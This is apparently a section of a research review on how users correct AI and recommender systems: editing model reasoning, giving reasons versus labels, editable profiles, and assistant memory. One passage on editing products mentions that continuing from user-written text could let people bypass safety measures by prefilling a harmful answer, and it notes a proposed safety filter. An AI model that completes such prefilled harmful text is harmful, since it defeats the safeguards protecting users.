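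These results concern answers, and most of the corrections came from a program with access to worked solutions. The developers compared the program with university students on 200 problems the model had failed. Within four rounds, the students' corrections led to the right answer on 172 problems and the program's on 150. This suggests that the program is a reasonable stand-in for people who know the subject, but users who can't find the faulty step won't know what to edit.

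The developers warn that a model may also follow a wrong edit and invent a justification for it. However, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that nine open models usually still reached the right answer after the researchers inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into their reasoning. Irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of that reasoning. The researchers tested only problems that all the models could already solve. People are more likely to step in on problems that a model gets wrong, where it may be less able to recover from a bad edit.

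Even a harmless-looking edit can lower accuracy. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning without changing its content, the original models became less accurate. The rewording had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which often came before a model corrected itself. A user who rewords all of the reasoning while fixing one step may therefore make the model more likely to get the answer wrong.

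### Editing a tree of reasons

When people ask a language model for advice on personal decisions, its reasoning may rest on assumptions that don't suit them. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for such questions called Hippo, which displays the model's reasoning as a branching tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part before the model writes its answer. Hippo also pauses when the reasoning requires information about the user, such as their holiday budget.

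Sixteen people used Hippo and a simpler version that showed the reasoning as ordinary text, which they could also edit. They considered two dilemmas, one about a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality and one about parents who can no longer manage their money. Afterwards, they rated each version on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
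| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Wish to use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | No |

People felt more in control with Hippo than with the plain text, but they could edit both, so the ability to edit can't explain the difference. One participant knew that the plain text was editable but didn't know where to start. Only four people added their own experiences or opinions to the plain text, and even in Hippo, people rarely made changes unless the program asked them a question. Their answers could affect the advice. For example, after one person explained that a friend tended to manipulate them, the response included a way to deal with that.

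All of these results are users' impressions. The dilemmas have no correct answers, and Pang and colleagues didn't systematically test how the edits changed the model's responses. The model's questions also made one participant doubt its ability, because they thought a good model wouldn't have to check with them so often.

*Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes something similar for an ordinary chat. A prompt tells the model to number its steps and ask for changes before giving a final answer. If the user replaces a step, the model is supposed to rewrite only the steps that depend on it. The replacement is still a new message and the old steps stay in the conversation, so the three failures of ordinary feedback could still occur, even though this looks like editing to the user. The paper gives one worked example, about treating minority dialects fairly, and doesn't test whether the method improves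 answers.

### Editing in products and newer models

Many users can't edit a model's reasoning directly because, according to Choi and colleagues, most commercial providers don't offer a way for programs to have a model continue from edited text. Such a feature could also help people get around safety measures by writing the start of a harmful answer and having the model finish it. Choi and colleagues suggest checking edits with a safety filter first. With commercial models, users can instead send the edit as a new prompt, as in *Deep Interaction*, but only if the model shows its reasoning. The method's developers have made it available with SafeWork-R1, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

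Neither team tested editing on the leading models of late 2026, but a recent experiment shows that newer models are still affected by their own earlier text. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the instructions for tasks either all at once or over several messages. All five did worse with the instructions spread out. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1.

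The researchers then replaced all of a model's earlier responses with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, this turned 51% of failures into successes but also 15% of successes into failures. They also tried replacing one response at a time in 157 failed conversations. In 48% of these, at least one replacement led to success, but some of these successes may be due to chance, since each conversation had several tries and a model's answer can change from one try to the next. Most single replacements changed nothing. The experiment did not involve corrections by users, but it suggests that deleting the right passage can help, while deleting everything also removes text needed for the answer.

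Finding that passage can be difficult when the user knows only that the result is wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, present a system called Loci that looks for the mistake in the assistant's record of what the user wants. Suppose someone asks for a flight no earlier than 6 p.m., and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." It also records "nonstop" and "under $400", then suggests a flight that the user rejects. Loci considers which other flights the user might want and scores each recorded requirement by the probability of the flights it rules out:

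score of a requirement = sum of the probabilities of the flights it excludes

If three equally likely flights remain, and "before 6 p.m." alone rules out two of them while "nonstop" alone rules out the third, these requirements score 2/3 and 1/3. "Under $400" rules out none and scores 0. Loci removes a requirement with a very high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and otherwise leaves the record unchanged. In tests on four kinds of task, it needed 46–79% fewer exchanges after a failed suggestion than the best alternative. Loci corrects a stored interpretation rather than written reasoning, but the user only has to reject the result and perhaps answer a question.

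Editing one answer doesn't change the model's weights. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a way to train a model on such edits so that the corrections last. If a model is told to reason in Chinese but starts in English, an editing program replaces a few words at a time until the model continues in Chinese. Training then uses only the replaced words, so the model doesn't have to imitate a whole rewritten answer.

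## When is an explanation worth more than another labelled example?

A user can drag a message to the right folder in a second or two. Finding the word that misled the program and choosing a better one takes longer, and the user may choose badly. But Teso and colleagues write that a few explanations are often worth many labels. Results from the test of EluciDebug were mixed, because the people who only labelled messages had better classifiers once the program could use every word. An explanation is worth more when it rules out more possibilities, and when the user knows the reason for the correction and can name it.

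### What a good reason saves

Suppose the right folder for a message depends on three of the 10,000 words in Alice's mail. There are about 167 billion ways to pick those three words. Each label ("sports" or "not sports") can at best halve the number of possibilities, so the program needs at least 38 labels to find the right three, even with ideally chosen messages. If Alice names the words, only eight combinations of present and absent words remain, and eight labelled messages, one for each combination, are enough to determine the rule. With a vocabulary of 20 words, there are only 1,140 ways to pick three, and the minimum without her explanation falls to 11 labels. An explanation therefore saves the most labels when the program has many features to choose from and only a few of them matter.

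Giving a reason can also take very little extra effort when the user is already reading the example to label it. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) mention an early scheme for searching documents in which a user who labelled a text "sports" also highlighted a word or two, such as "goalie".

Their own work concerns features that separate two examples, as stripes separate a zebra from a horse. This may be easier than saying what matters in general. Learning goes in rounds:

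1. A new example arrives.
2. The program predicts its label and shows an earlier example with that label as the explanation.
3. If the prediction is right, the user does nothing.
4. If it is wrong, the user gives the right label and names a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks.

Experts who write ripple-down rules do much the same when they compare a new case with a stored one. Suppose the program files Bob's note about the budget under sports and shows last week's hockey note as its reason. Alice changes the label to "project" and points to the word "budget". The program then adds a condition to its hockey rule to exclude messages that mention the budget.

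The theory assumes that the examples fall into m groups and that everything in a group has the same label. For any two groups with different labels, there must also be a feature that every member of one group has and no member of the other has. Only the user has to know the groups. Under these assumptions, an algorithm from 2018 makes at most m² mistakes. It creates at most one rule per group, each after a mistake. Every later mistake with that rule adds a condition that excludes another group, which can happen at most m − 1 times. Each rule therefore accounts for at most m mistakes, and there are at most m rules. With ten groups, the program makes at most 100 mistakes, whether there are a thousand features or a million.

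This kind of feedback also makes it practical to learn some rules that are computationally hard to learn from labels alone. An example is a rule met by any of several combinations of features, such as "hockey and playoffs, or baseball and innings".

Real users make mistakes, and real categories have exceptions, such as the platypus among mammals. If the program treats every exception as a group of its own, the number of groups can grow with the number of features, and the guarantee becomes useless. Dasgupta and Sabato's algorithm therefore changes a rule only after the user has named the same feature several times, and it deletes rules that collect too many conditions. Its limit is

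mistakes ≤ (m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

Here k is the number of exceptions, and s is the largest number of them that can lead the user to name the same misleading feature for the same rule. With ten groups, five exceptions and s equal to 1, the limit is 15 × 25, or 375 mistakes, more than three times the 110 that the formula gives without exceptions. The number of features still doesn't appear in the formula.

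The assumption about separating features is hard to meet, because Bob can write about last night's match without using the word "hockey", and a project note can include the word. Under the theory, the user can name a combination of words instead, but Alice would have to think of one that covers the whole group.

### What people suggest when they can say anything

*Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) studied what feedback people give when they can give it in any form. Thirteen students without a computer science background received printed emails from the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron. A program had sorted the emails into four folders, and each printout explained the program's choice with a rule, a list of words, or the most similar earlier message. The students could say, write or draw anything that might improve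 the program, and they made 331 suggestions.

| Suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use or ignore certain words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in company news |
| Change a word's importance | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine words | 5% | Treat a first and last name as one item |
| Use relations | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
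| Other | 16% | Use equal numbers of words for and against a folder |

Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two learning methods they used could take in slightly over half of the suggestions. About 27% of the suggestions concerned words, weights or combinations and needed only knowledge of English, which a program could get from large collections of text. Another 24% were of the same kinds but needed common sense, which was harder to supply at the time. Most of the rest went beyond what the methods could represent. For example, one student wanted a message filed under company news because the chairman had sent it, but neither program had information about who the chairman was.

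The students disagreed with the program about 28% of the emails. Judged by the owner's filing, they were right on 22% of all emails and wrong on 6%. The owner had filed another 22% differently from both the student and the program. The owner may have misfiled some of these, but may also have known things that no outsider could. Alice has that knowledge about her own mail, so the study could understate what she would contribute.

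Stumpf and colleagues then tried two ways of adding the students' word suggestions to a naive Bayes classifier, the kind that EluciDebug later used. The classifier was trained on 50 emails and sorted 371 others into two of the folders.

The first method turned the students' feedback into constraints. The program deleted any word a student had rejected and forced the words a student favoured to count towards the chosen folder. In some versions, the favoured words had to count for more than the best words the program had found itself.

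The second method, user co-training, treated the student's words as a second classifier. For each unsorted message, the program counted the student's words for each folder and multiplied the count by its own confidence in that folder. It then added the ten clearest cases to its training data. A bad suggestion could therefore cause the program to mislabel some examples but couldn't set a weight directly.

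The table shows the average accuracy across students. The row for constraints gives the mildest version, and the stricter ones did about as well.

| Method | Suggestions on word lists | Suggestions on similar messages |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected folders only | 64% | 64% |
| Constraints | 59% | 61% |
| User co-training | 77% | 68% |

The same suggestions helped or hurt depending on how the program used them. Even 77% is a modest result, because a program that put every test email in the personal folder would have scored 76% (283 of the 371 belonged there).

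Individual results varied far more than the averages. When the program treated comments on the word lists as constraints, one student's comments raised accuracy from 44% to 79%, while another's lowered it from 65% to 30%. Students often named the most obvious word, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news. These reasons were correct but added nothing, because the program had already learned those words. In other cases, the constraints forced the classifier into poor settings for everything else.

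In an experiment by Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), a classifier received suggestions about words while it was still learning from its first few examples. The suggestions improved accuracy, but the classifier's behaviour often varied widely at first. A user's reasons can help most when examples are scarce, but there is also little evidence then to counter a bad reason.

### Do people know their own reasons?

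A user can give a fluent reason that is false. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as the reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

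In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which doubled the chance that they would later give a related answer. For example, students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. When asked why they had given that answer, students offered reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their responses by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by observing the actual one. In a third experiment that supports this, students read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted almost the same effect. If the readers had been observing their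 own reactions, they should have judged the effect more accurately than students who were guessing.

These experiments show that reports can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes. They also acknowledge that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

More recent evidence gives more reason to trust users' explanations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. On a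 scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw the same choices, and earned money for accurate guesses of these weights, scored 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The choosers apparently knew something about their reasons that their choices alone didn't reveal.

Participants were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Some people weigh every attribute, while others use a shortcut, such as deciding by just one. Only 35–47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. This suggests that a correction tool can reasonably ask users how much a feature matters, but that asking for the complete rule requires more care.

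The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes and told them at the start to notice how they chose. The position of a pair of stockings wouldn't have been on such a list, because nobody thinks of it as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson likewise expected people to be right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own insight didn't predict it, so a system can't identify reliable users by asking them how well they know themselves.

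Asking people to explain a preference can change it. In the first study in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students judged brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. In the second, 243 students considered college courses. Analysing reasons moved their choices away from expert opinion, and so did rating every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons may settle on poor criteria and base their choices on them.

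Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often form satisfactory preferences when left to themselves, and that thinking about reasons can change their attitudes when a contrary reason happens to come to mind. A program that requires a reason for every correction may therefore learn preferences that users changed because of being asked for a reason.

### Rules, skills and pointing

Alice's rule for hockey mail avoids most of this problem. She is deciding where hockey messages should go, so she doesn't have to discover what caused her to drag one to sports. She can state the rule, apply it to another message and see whether she likes the result. A laboratory's rule for handling a test result works the same way if the staff follow it knowingly.

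People often can't say how they perceive or remember something. Nisbett and Wilson point out that it would be absurd to ask people how far they relied on converging lines when they judged depth. Someone who is asked for their mother's maiden name can answer at once but can't say how they remembered it. Likewise, Alice may recognise Bob in hundreds of photographs without knowing which features of his face she uses. If a program asks her why, she might mention his nose because noses are a plausible answer, so her reason might not be good evidence even though her labels would be.

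Users who can't easily state the rule they follow can still do more than label examples, by pointing to the feature that matters. Tao and Shokri used photographs of two bird species that look alike except for the size of their beaks. A birdwatcher can mark the beak to narrow the program's search, then leave the program to learn the size difference from the labels, without having to describe exactly how large the beak should be.

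### Where the gains appear

In Tao and Shokri's experiments, one drawing with the relevant part marked was worth about five or ten unmarked drawings, depending on the test. In the test with foxes and cats, networks that learned from 50 drawings with the relevant part of the head marked scored 77.2% on plain triangles and circles, while networks without marks needed 500 drawings to reach 76.4%. In another test, networks had to learn whether a triangle pointed up or down. They scored 71.0% with ten marked drawings and 71.3% with 50 unmarked ones.

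How many labelled examples an explanation was worth depended on the data. When nine tenths of the fox and cat drawings came from one class, marks raised the score from 56.1% to 61.8% with 50 drawings but gave no advantage with 1,000. Marking only the rarer class, five of the 50 drawings, raised the score to 58.0%. The tasks also favoured explanations, because one visible property decided every answer and the marks always showed it.

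On realistic text, explanations may not improve accuracy if the test data resemble the training data. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) studied models that classify texts as positive or negative, using training texts in which people had highlighted the relevant passages. The highlighting made little difference on new texts from the same source, but models trained with it did significantly better on texts from other sources. The benefit also depended on the task.

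The earlier test in which workers switched off features of text classifiers had a similar pattern. An unreliable feature still works on data from the same source as the training data, so removing it doesn't improve accuracy there. A developer who measures accuracy only on such data may conclude that the explanations were useless, even if they made the model more reliable on other data.

### What large language models already know

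Stumpf and colleagues' classifier started with 50 emails and no knowledge of English. Two thirds of the students' suggestions supplied knowledge of English or common sense, such as the idea that "qualifications" belongs with résumés. A large language model has already learned such associations from its training text before it processes any of Alice's mail. Those suggestions would add little, so explanations have probably lost much of their old advantage over labelled examples.

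Such a model can't learn Alice's private arrangement from public text, but she can write her rule for Bob's mail, including its order, as a one-sentence instruction. The instruction is an explanation that doesn't need a labelled example attached, though a few examples could still show what she means by "about the project".

Experiments by Ni and by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that, for questions with public answers, a detailed correction matters most when the model's own faulty reasoning is still in view or when the model is small. Neither experiment compares a private rule with a set of labelled examples, which is the choice Alice faces.

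### Choosing between a reason and a label

A user should consider giving a reason instead of another labelled example when there are few examples, few features matter, and the user knows the reason and can name or point to it.

| Task | Examples available | Features that matter | Can the user give the reason? | Better feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting Bob's hockey mail | Few | One or two words | Yes, Alice made the rule | A reason |
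| Recognising Bob's face | A few hundred | Many, in combination | Not reliably | Labels |
| Sorting thousands of articles by topic | Many, quick to label | Many words | Only partly | Labels, with a few reasons |
| Telling two similar birds apart | Few | Size of the beak | By pointing | Labels with marked regions |
| Recognising horses when many photographs carry a source tag | Many | One tag to ignore | Yes, once someone notices it | A reason |

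The horse photographs don't meet the first condition, because there are plenty of examples. But more labels don't help if every new horse picture carries the same tag, and the user won't know to look for pictures without it until they suspect the tag.

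## Do personal preferences suit this kind of correction?

Sorting Bob's hockey mail is an easy case because Alice made up the rule herself. Most preferences are vaguer. People have tastes in films, news and the tone of their emails that they often never put into words. They can still correct a system that gets these preferences wrong, but they seem to do it better by reacting to particular results than by adjusting a list of words.

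One reason to let users correct a system's account of their preferences is that nobody can overrule Alice about whether she enjoyed a film. A film service may have millions of customers but only a few dozen ratings from Alice, which many different preferences could explain. Her interests also change. If she takes up painting, a system that learns only from her behaviour has to wait until she has watched some videos about it, and it may not show her any. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta add in *CLEAR* (2026) that users can't tell from reacting to single items what lasting preference the system has inferred, or whether a correction is still in effect.

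But Alice can know that she liked a film without knowing why, or which film she will like next. The experiments with stockings and jam are a warning against relying too heavily on the reasons people give. Preferences also vary from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

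### When editing a profile made it worse

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) describes YourNews, a website that recommended news based on what a person had already read. It built a profile from the 100 most important words in those articles and ranked new articles by their similarity to this profile. In one version, users could see the words, remove any of them with a click and add their own, and the recommendations changed immediately.

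Ten graduate students acted as analysts collecting articles for two reports, one on school shootings and one on contaminated food. Each student used the editable version for one topic and an ordinary version for the other.

| Result | Ordinary version | Editable version |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant items among those collected | 87% | 75% |
| Main events covered, contaminated food | 75% | 60% |
| Main events covered, school shootings | 78% | 71% |

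The students who edited most got the worst recommendations. On the school shootings, two students who changed nothing got top-20 lists that were 94% and 100% relevant. Another, who removed fifteen words and added one, got a list that was only 30% relevant. Removing a word seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding one. Yet the students rated their experience with the editable version slightly higher (3.9 against 3.4 out of 5, not a significant difference) and were just as confident that it could find useful information. Ahn and colleagues suspect that they couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones.

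With ten students, these results are uncertain, and some of the correlation may arise because poor recommendations give people more reason to edit. YourNews also kept recommending stories that repeated old information. Students may have removed words to get rid of those stories, which would lower the score because the repeats still counted as relevant. But this doesn't easily explain why their reports were also worse.

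The study also provides little evidence about personal preferences. The researchers chose the topics and judged which articles were relevant, so the students had no special authority over either. The students had to guess which words would bring up the right articles, which is closer to debugging than to expressing a preference.

Other studies of editable news profiles also give reasons for caution. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky reached the same conclusion with another system from the same university. In an earlier study that Ahn and colleagues cite, Waern found that editing improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones. This could explain why people did better with EluciDebug. Its users had a weak model to improve, while the students who left YourNews alone already had good recommendations.

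Some later results are more favourable. di Sciascio and Brusilovsky found that a search tool with several controls outperformed a simpler tool when people actively used all the controls. But the better tool also drew on information about other users, so the controls may not fully explain the difference. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), members of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes looking for films with each of two systems. They rated their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 when they could describe what they wanted in ordinary language and 4.9 when they couldn't, without reporting significantly more effort. These people were choosing films for themselves, so their satisfaction is stronger evidence than that of students working on an assigned topic, though they hadn't necessarily watched the films they were judging.

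### Correcting the reason for a recommendation

Users don't have to know which words or features to change. In the method Ghazimatin and Saha Roy present in *ELIXIR* (2021), users only judge whether two films are alike in a way they enjoy.

Suppose a service recommends *Fight Club* to Alice because she liked *The Prestige* and *Pulp Fiction*. *Fight Club* has a surprise ending like *The Prestige* and violence like *Pulp Fiction*. Alice loves surprise endings but hates violence, and she liked *Pulp Fiction* for its cast and dark humour. If she rejects only *Fight Club*, her rejection doesn't show what she disliked about it. If she rejects *Pulp Fiction* as well, she contradicts her earlier opinion. With ELIXIR, she instead indicates whether she likes what *Fight Club* has in common with each of the other films. She answers yes for *The Prestige* and no for *Pulp Fiction*, without having to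 name the violence.

The program describes each film with a list of numbers, v, and learns one more list for Alice, w, which it adds to every film. It then measures how similar two films are for her:

similarity for Alice = cos(v₁ + w, v₂ + w)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The program sets w to raise the similarity of pairs Alice approved and lower it for pairs she rejected, with a penalty that keeps w small.

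In a simplified example, each film has only two numbers, one for a surprise ending and one for violence. *Fight Club* is (1, 1), *The Prestige* is (1, 0) and *Pulp Fiction* is (0, 1). At first, *Fight Club* has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others. If w is (0, −0.5), its similarity falls to 0.60 for *The Prestige* and 0.45 for *Pulp Fiction*. *Pulp Fiction* now counts less as a reason to recommend *Fight Club*, although Alice's approval of *Pulp Fiction* hasn't changed. The real lists have 20 unnamed numbers.

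One answer would give the program very little to learn from, so it finds the ten films most similar to a blend of the two and applies Alice's answer to pairs among them. The correction therefore has a wide scope, but only for Alice.

Ghazimatin and Saha Roy tested the method with 25 students, who each listed 50 films they liked, rated 30 recommendations and judged 300 pairs. The students then rated new recommendations that were based on different parts of this feedback.

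| Feedback used | Liked among the top five films |
|---|---|
| 30 film ratings | 37% |
| 30 pairs, each with the film that contributed most to the recommendation | 59% |
| 150 pairs with the five films that contributed most | 51% |
| 150 pairs with the five least similar films from the student's list | 50% |
| Film ratings and the 150 explanation pairs | 54% |
| Film ratings and the 150 dissimilar pairs | 49% |

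With equal amounts of feedback, judging pairs was much more useful than rating films. It also helped with books, where the share rose from 34% to 53%. But when the program used no film ratings, pairs unrelated to the system's reasons were almost as useful as real explanations. Much of the gain therefore came from comparing films at all, and less from correcting an explanation. The comparison with ordinary ratings is also a little unfair, because this recommender could use students' dislikes of pairs but could learn only from likes when they rated single films.

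These results answer Ahn and colleagues better than a satisfaction score does, because the students rated each recommendation and were the authority on the outcome. They also never had to predict the effect of their feedback.

### Profiles in plain language

A language model can summarize someone's history in a short profile, such as "You like romantic comedies with authentic love stories", which is easier to edit than a list of weighted words. *SteerEval* (2026) points out that earlier researchers largely assumed that editing such a profile would change the recommendations.

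*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) tested this assumption on an existing system. One language model summarises a person's reviews, and another predicts the person's rating of a film from that summary and the film's title or description. The system was competitive with conventional recommenders by the usual measures.

The researchers then replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers, and had the system rate the same 330 films again. Predicted ratings rose by 0.09 for crime films, 0.07 for action films and 0.06 for romances, but the differences between genres were not statistically significant. The edit hardly affected which films a user would see, with crime films rising from 28% to 30% of the top 50.

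The profile mainly measured how generously the person rates films. It accounted for about half of the variation in predicted ratings, but most of this effect was the same for every film. Only 16% of the variation depended on the combination of person and film, where personal taste would have to appear.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the way the system was trained. It learned to predict ratings for films that people had already chosen to watch, which taught it little about which films they would choose. To check this, the researchers mixed one film that a person had liked with 99 they hadn't rated. On average, the system placed the liked film above 51% of the others, which is no better than chance. Ranking films by popularity achieved 70%. A conventional model trained to rank films achieved 81%, but that model has no profile that a person could read. The system therefore needs both an accurate,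 readable profile and training in how to use it for the choice that the user wants to influence.

### Editing interests on Instagram

Instagram lets people see and edit a list of their supposed interests on a page called Your Algorithm. Guo and colleagues describe the system behind it, which also works on Facebook.

A language model first proposes interests based on someone's recent activity. The program looks for posts and videos in the person's history that support each one, drops interests with too little support and displays some of the rest. If a user removes "reality TV" and adds "painting", the program stores both edits separately from the model's guesses. The edits take priority over later guesses until the user changes them.

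An added interest would still have little effect if the feed contained no suitable videos. The program therefore searches for videos about painting, raises their scores and can reserve a few places for them near the top. It also tracks how many the user has seen recently, so that painting doesn't take over the feed. The user's responses to these videos become part of the ordinary history, and the recommender gradually learns which painting videos suit this person.

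In a survey, 393 users judged 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate, but this figure doesn't account for interests missing from the list. In a separate test, users confirmed suggested interests and added any the program had missed. About 81% of the program's first ten suggestions matched this fuller list, but the F1 score was only 0.40, so ten suggestions must have left out many of a typical person's interests. Users can correct a wrong entry when they see it, but they have to think of missing interests themselves.

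Guo and colleagues also tested whether additions take effect. They switched off parts of the system one after another for randomly chosen groups of users and measured how often a newly added interest led to matching videos the same day. This rate fell by 8.7 percentage points when they switched off the higher scores, 11.1 for the reserved places and 13.7 for the special search, though these figures depend on the order in which they switched off the parts. Removed interests also reappeared less often when the system ranked similar videos lower.

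All of these figures come from Meta, and they measure whether the videos appear in people's feeds, not whether people enjoy their feeds more. An outsider could check the effect of an edit by setting up pairs of similar accounts, adding an interest to one account in each pair and comparing the feeds.

### Learning from a user's edits

People who use a writing assistant often correct its drafts without giving a reason. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework for learning from such edits, and CIPHER, a method that implements it. CIPHER has a language model compare the draft with the edited version and describe a preference that would explain the changes. It stores this description with the context of the request. For similar requests, it retrieves the relevant descriptions and adds them to the instructions for the next draft.

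Learning from edits requires no extra work from the user, but the reason behind an edit is often unclear. If Alice deletes "I hope this finds you well" from an email to Bob, she may dislike the phrase, want shorter emails or find it too formal for a friend. Each explanation leads to a different next draft. Because CIPHER stores its guess about the reason in words, a program could display it and let Alice correct it, so she would only have to explain edits the program had misunderstood.

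CIPHER did better than other methods on two tasks, but in both, GPT-4 simulated the user and edited according to a fixed preference. Real people may edit the same sentence differently on another day, and the researchers left testing with people to future work.

### How an assistant remembers a correction

Programs built on language models can also store corrections that users state outright. MemPrompt, from 2022, let people correct how GPT-3 had understood a question. If someone asked for a word similar to "good" and got one that only sounded like it, they could explain that they wanted a word with a similar meaning. The program stored the explanation and added it to later questions of the same kind. TeachMe, from the same year, answered science questions with a chain of statements and stored users' corrections to false ones. Neither program changed the weights of the underlying model.

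Newer systems have to manage many more notes, including some that contradict each other. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that Huawei researchers built for AI assistants. Suppose Alice's assistant drafts a five-paragraph project update, and she replies, "Too long. Bob reads my updates on his phone, so keep them under 100 words." The memory would process this correction in five steps.

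1. **Notice it.** The program goes through the recent conversation and looks for replies that correct the assistant. Alice can also correct a stored note directly by describing what is wrong with it.
2. **Decide how long it should last.** A correction can apply to the current task, to a certain kind of situation, or in general. "Make this one shorter" would apply only to the current draft, so the program wouldn't store it. Alice's comment applies to a kind of situation, so the program stores it with a condition: "when writing project updates to Bob".
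3. **Compare it with older notes.** The program finds related notes and then adds a note, changes one, deletes one or does nothing. If an older note reads "Alice likes detailed project updates", it should still apply to everyone except Bob.
4. **Tidy up.** Later, the program collects notes about the same person or thing and looks for duplicates and contradictions. If a newer note replaces an older one, it archives the old note and records the link between them.
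5. **Retrieve it.** When Alice asks for another update, the program searches for notes with similar words or a similar meaning and passes the best matches to the assistant.

The condition in step 2 works much like an exception in ripple-down rules, but here a language model has to infer it from an offhand remark. If the model overlooks "Bob", it will also shorten Alice's reports to her manager. If it applies the comment to only one draft, she will have to repeat it next week.

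Liang and colleagues tested how well the memory resolves contradictions, using questions about facts that later text had changed. With GPT-5 mini, tidying up raised accuracy from 90% to 92% on questions about a single fact and from 19% to 25% on questions that combined several. The test always counts the latest statement as correct, even when it is false. For example, the program had to accept that Nobuhiro Watsuki, who created the manga *Rurouni Kenshin*, was famous for the cartoon *The Fairly OddParents*. This rule suits many changes of preference, but it lets a mistaken correction replace a true note.

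Only one worked example covers corrections from users. A woman had written that meeting a friend for tea would be a relief, while a big dinner felt impossible. The assistant first predicted that she would accept an invitation to play board games with several friends. After the feedback process added more specific notes, the assistant correctly chose coffee and shopping with one friend. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single case doesn't show how much feedback helps overall.

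*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) stores the assistant's lessons in ordinary text files, which the user can also read and edit. After criticism, the assistant writes down a general lesson. For example, if a reviewer objects that the second paragraph doesn't mix the senses, the assistant notes that it should describe colours that make sounds and sounds that have a taste. It can create a new file or update an old one. Before the next task, it looks through the file names and opens the files that seem relevant.

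Over twelve writing tasks of mixed types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback and memory and 0.52 without either. Another language model gave both the feedback and the scores, using fixed criteria for each type of task. General lessons work well here because the criteria never change. Gallego's instructions told the assistant to aim for general notes, which could work less well for a real user who wanted something only once.

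### Memories where they don't belong

A memory can be accurate and still make an answer worse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the example of someone who once asked for explanations tailored to their profession and now wants a general overview of a topic. An assistant that applies the old preference will answer too narrowly.

To find out how often people want their memories used, the researchers recruited 87 ChatGPT users. Each person built a profile from their past conversations, ChatGPT's existing memories and recent events in their life. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked. The same model wrote both answers, one with nine memories from the profile and one without. The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories.

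| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred GPT-5.2's answers with memories in 44% of comparisons and its answers without them in 35%. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were similar, at 48% and 36%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, people more often preferred the answers without memories, by 60% to 31%.

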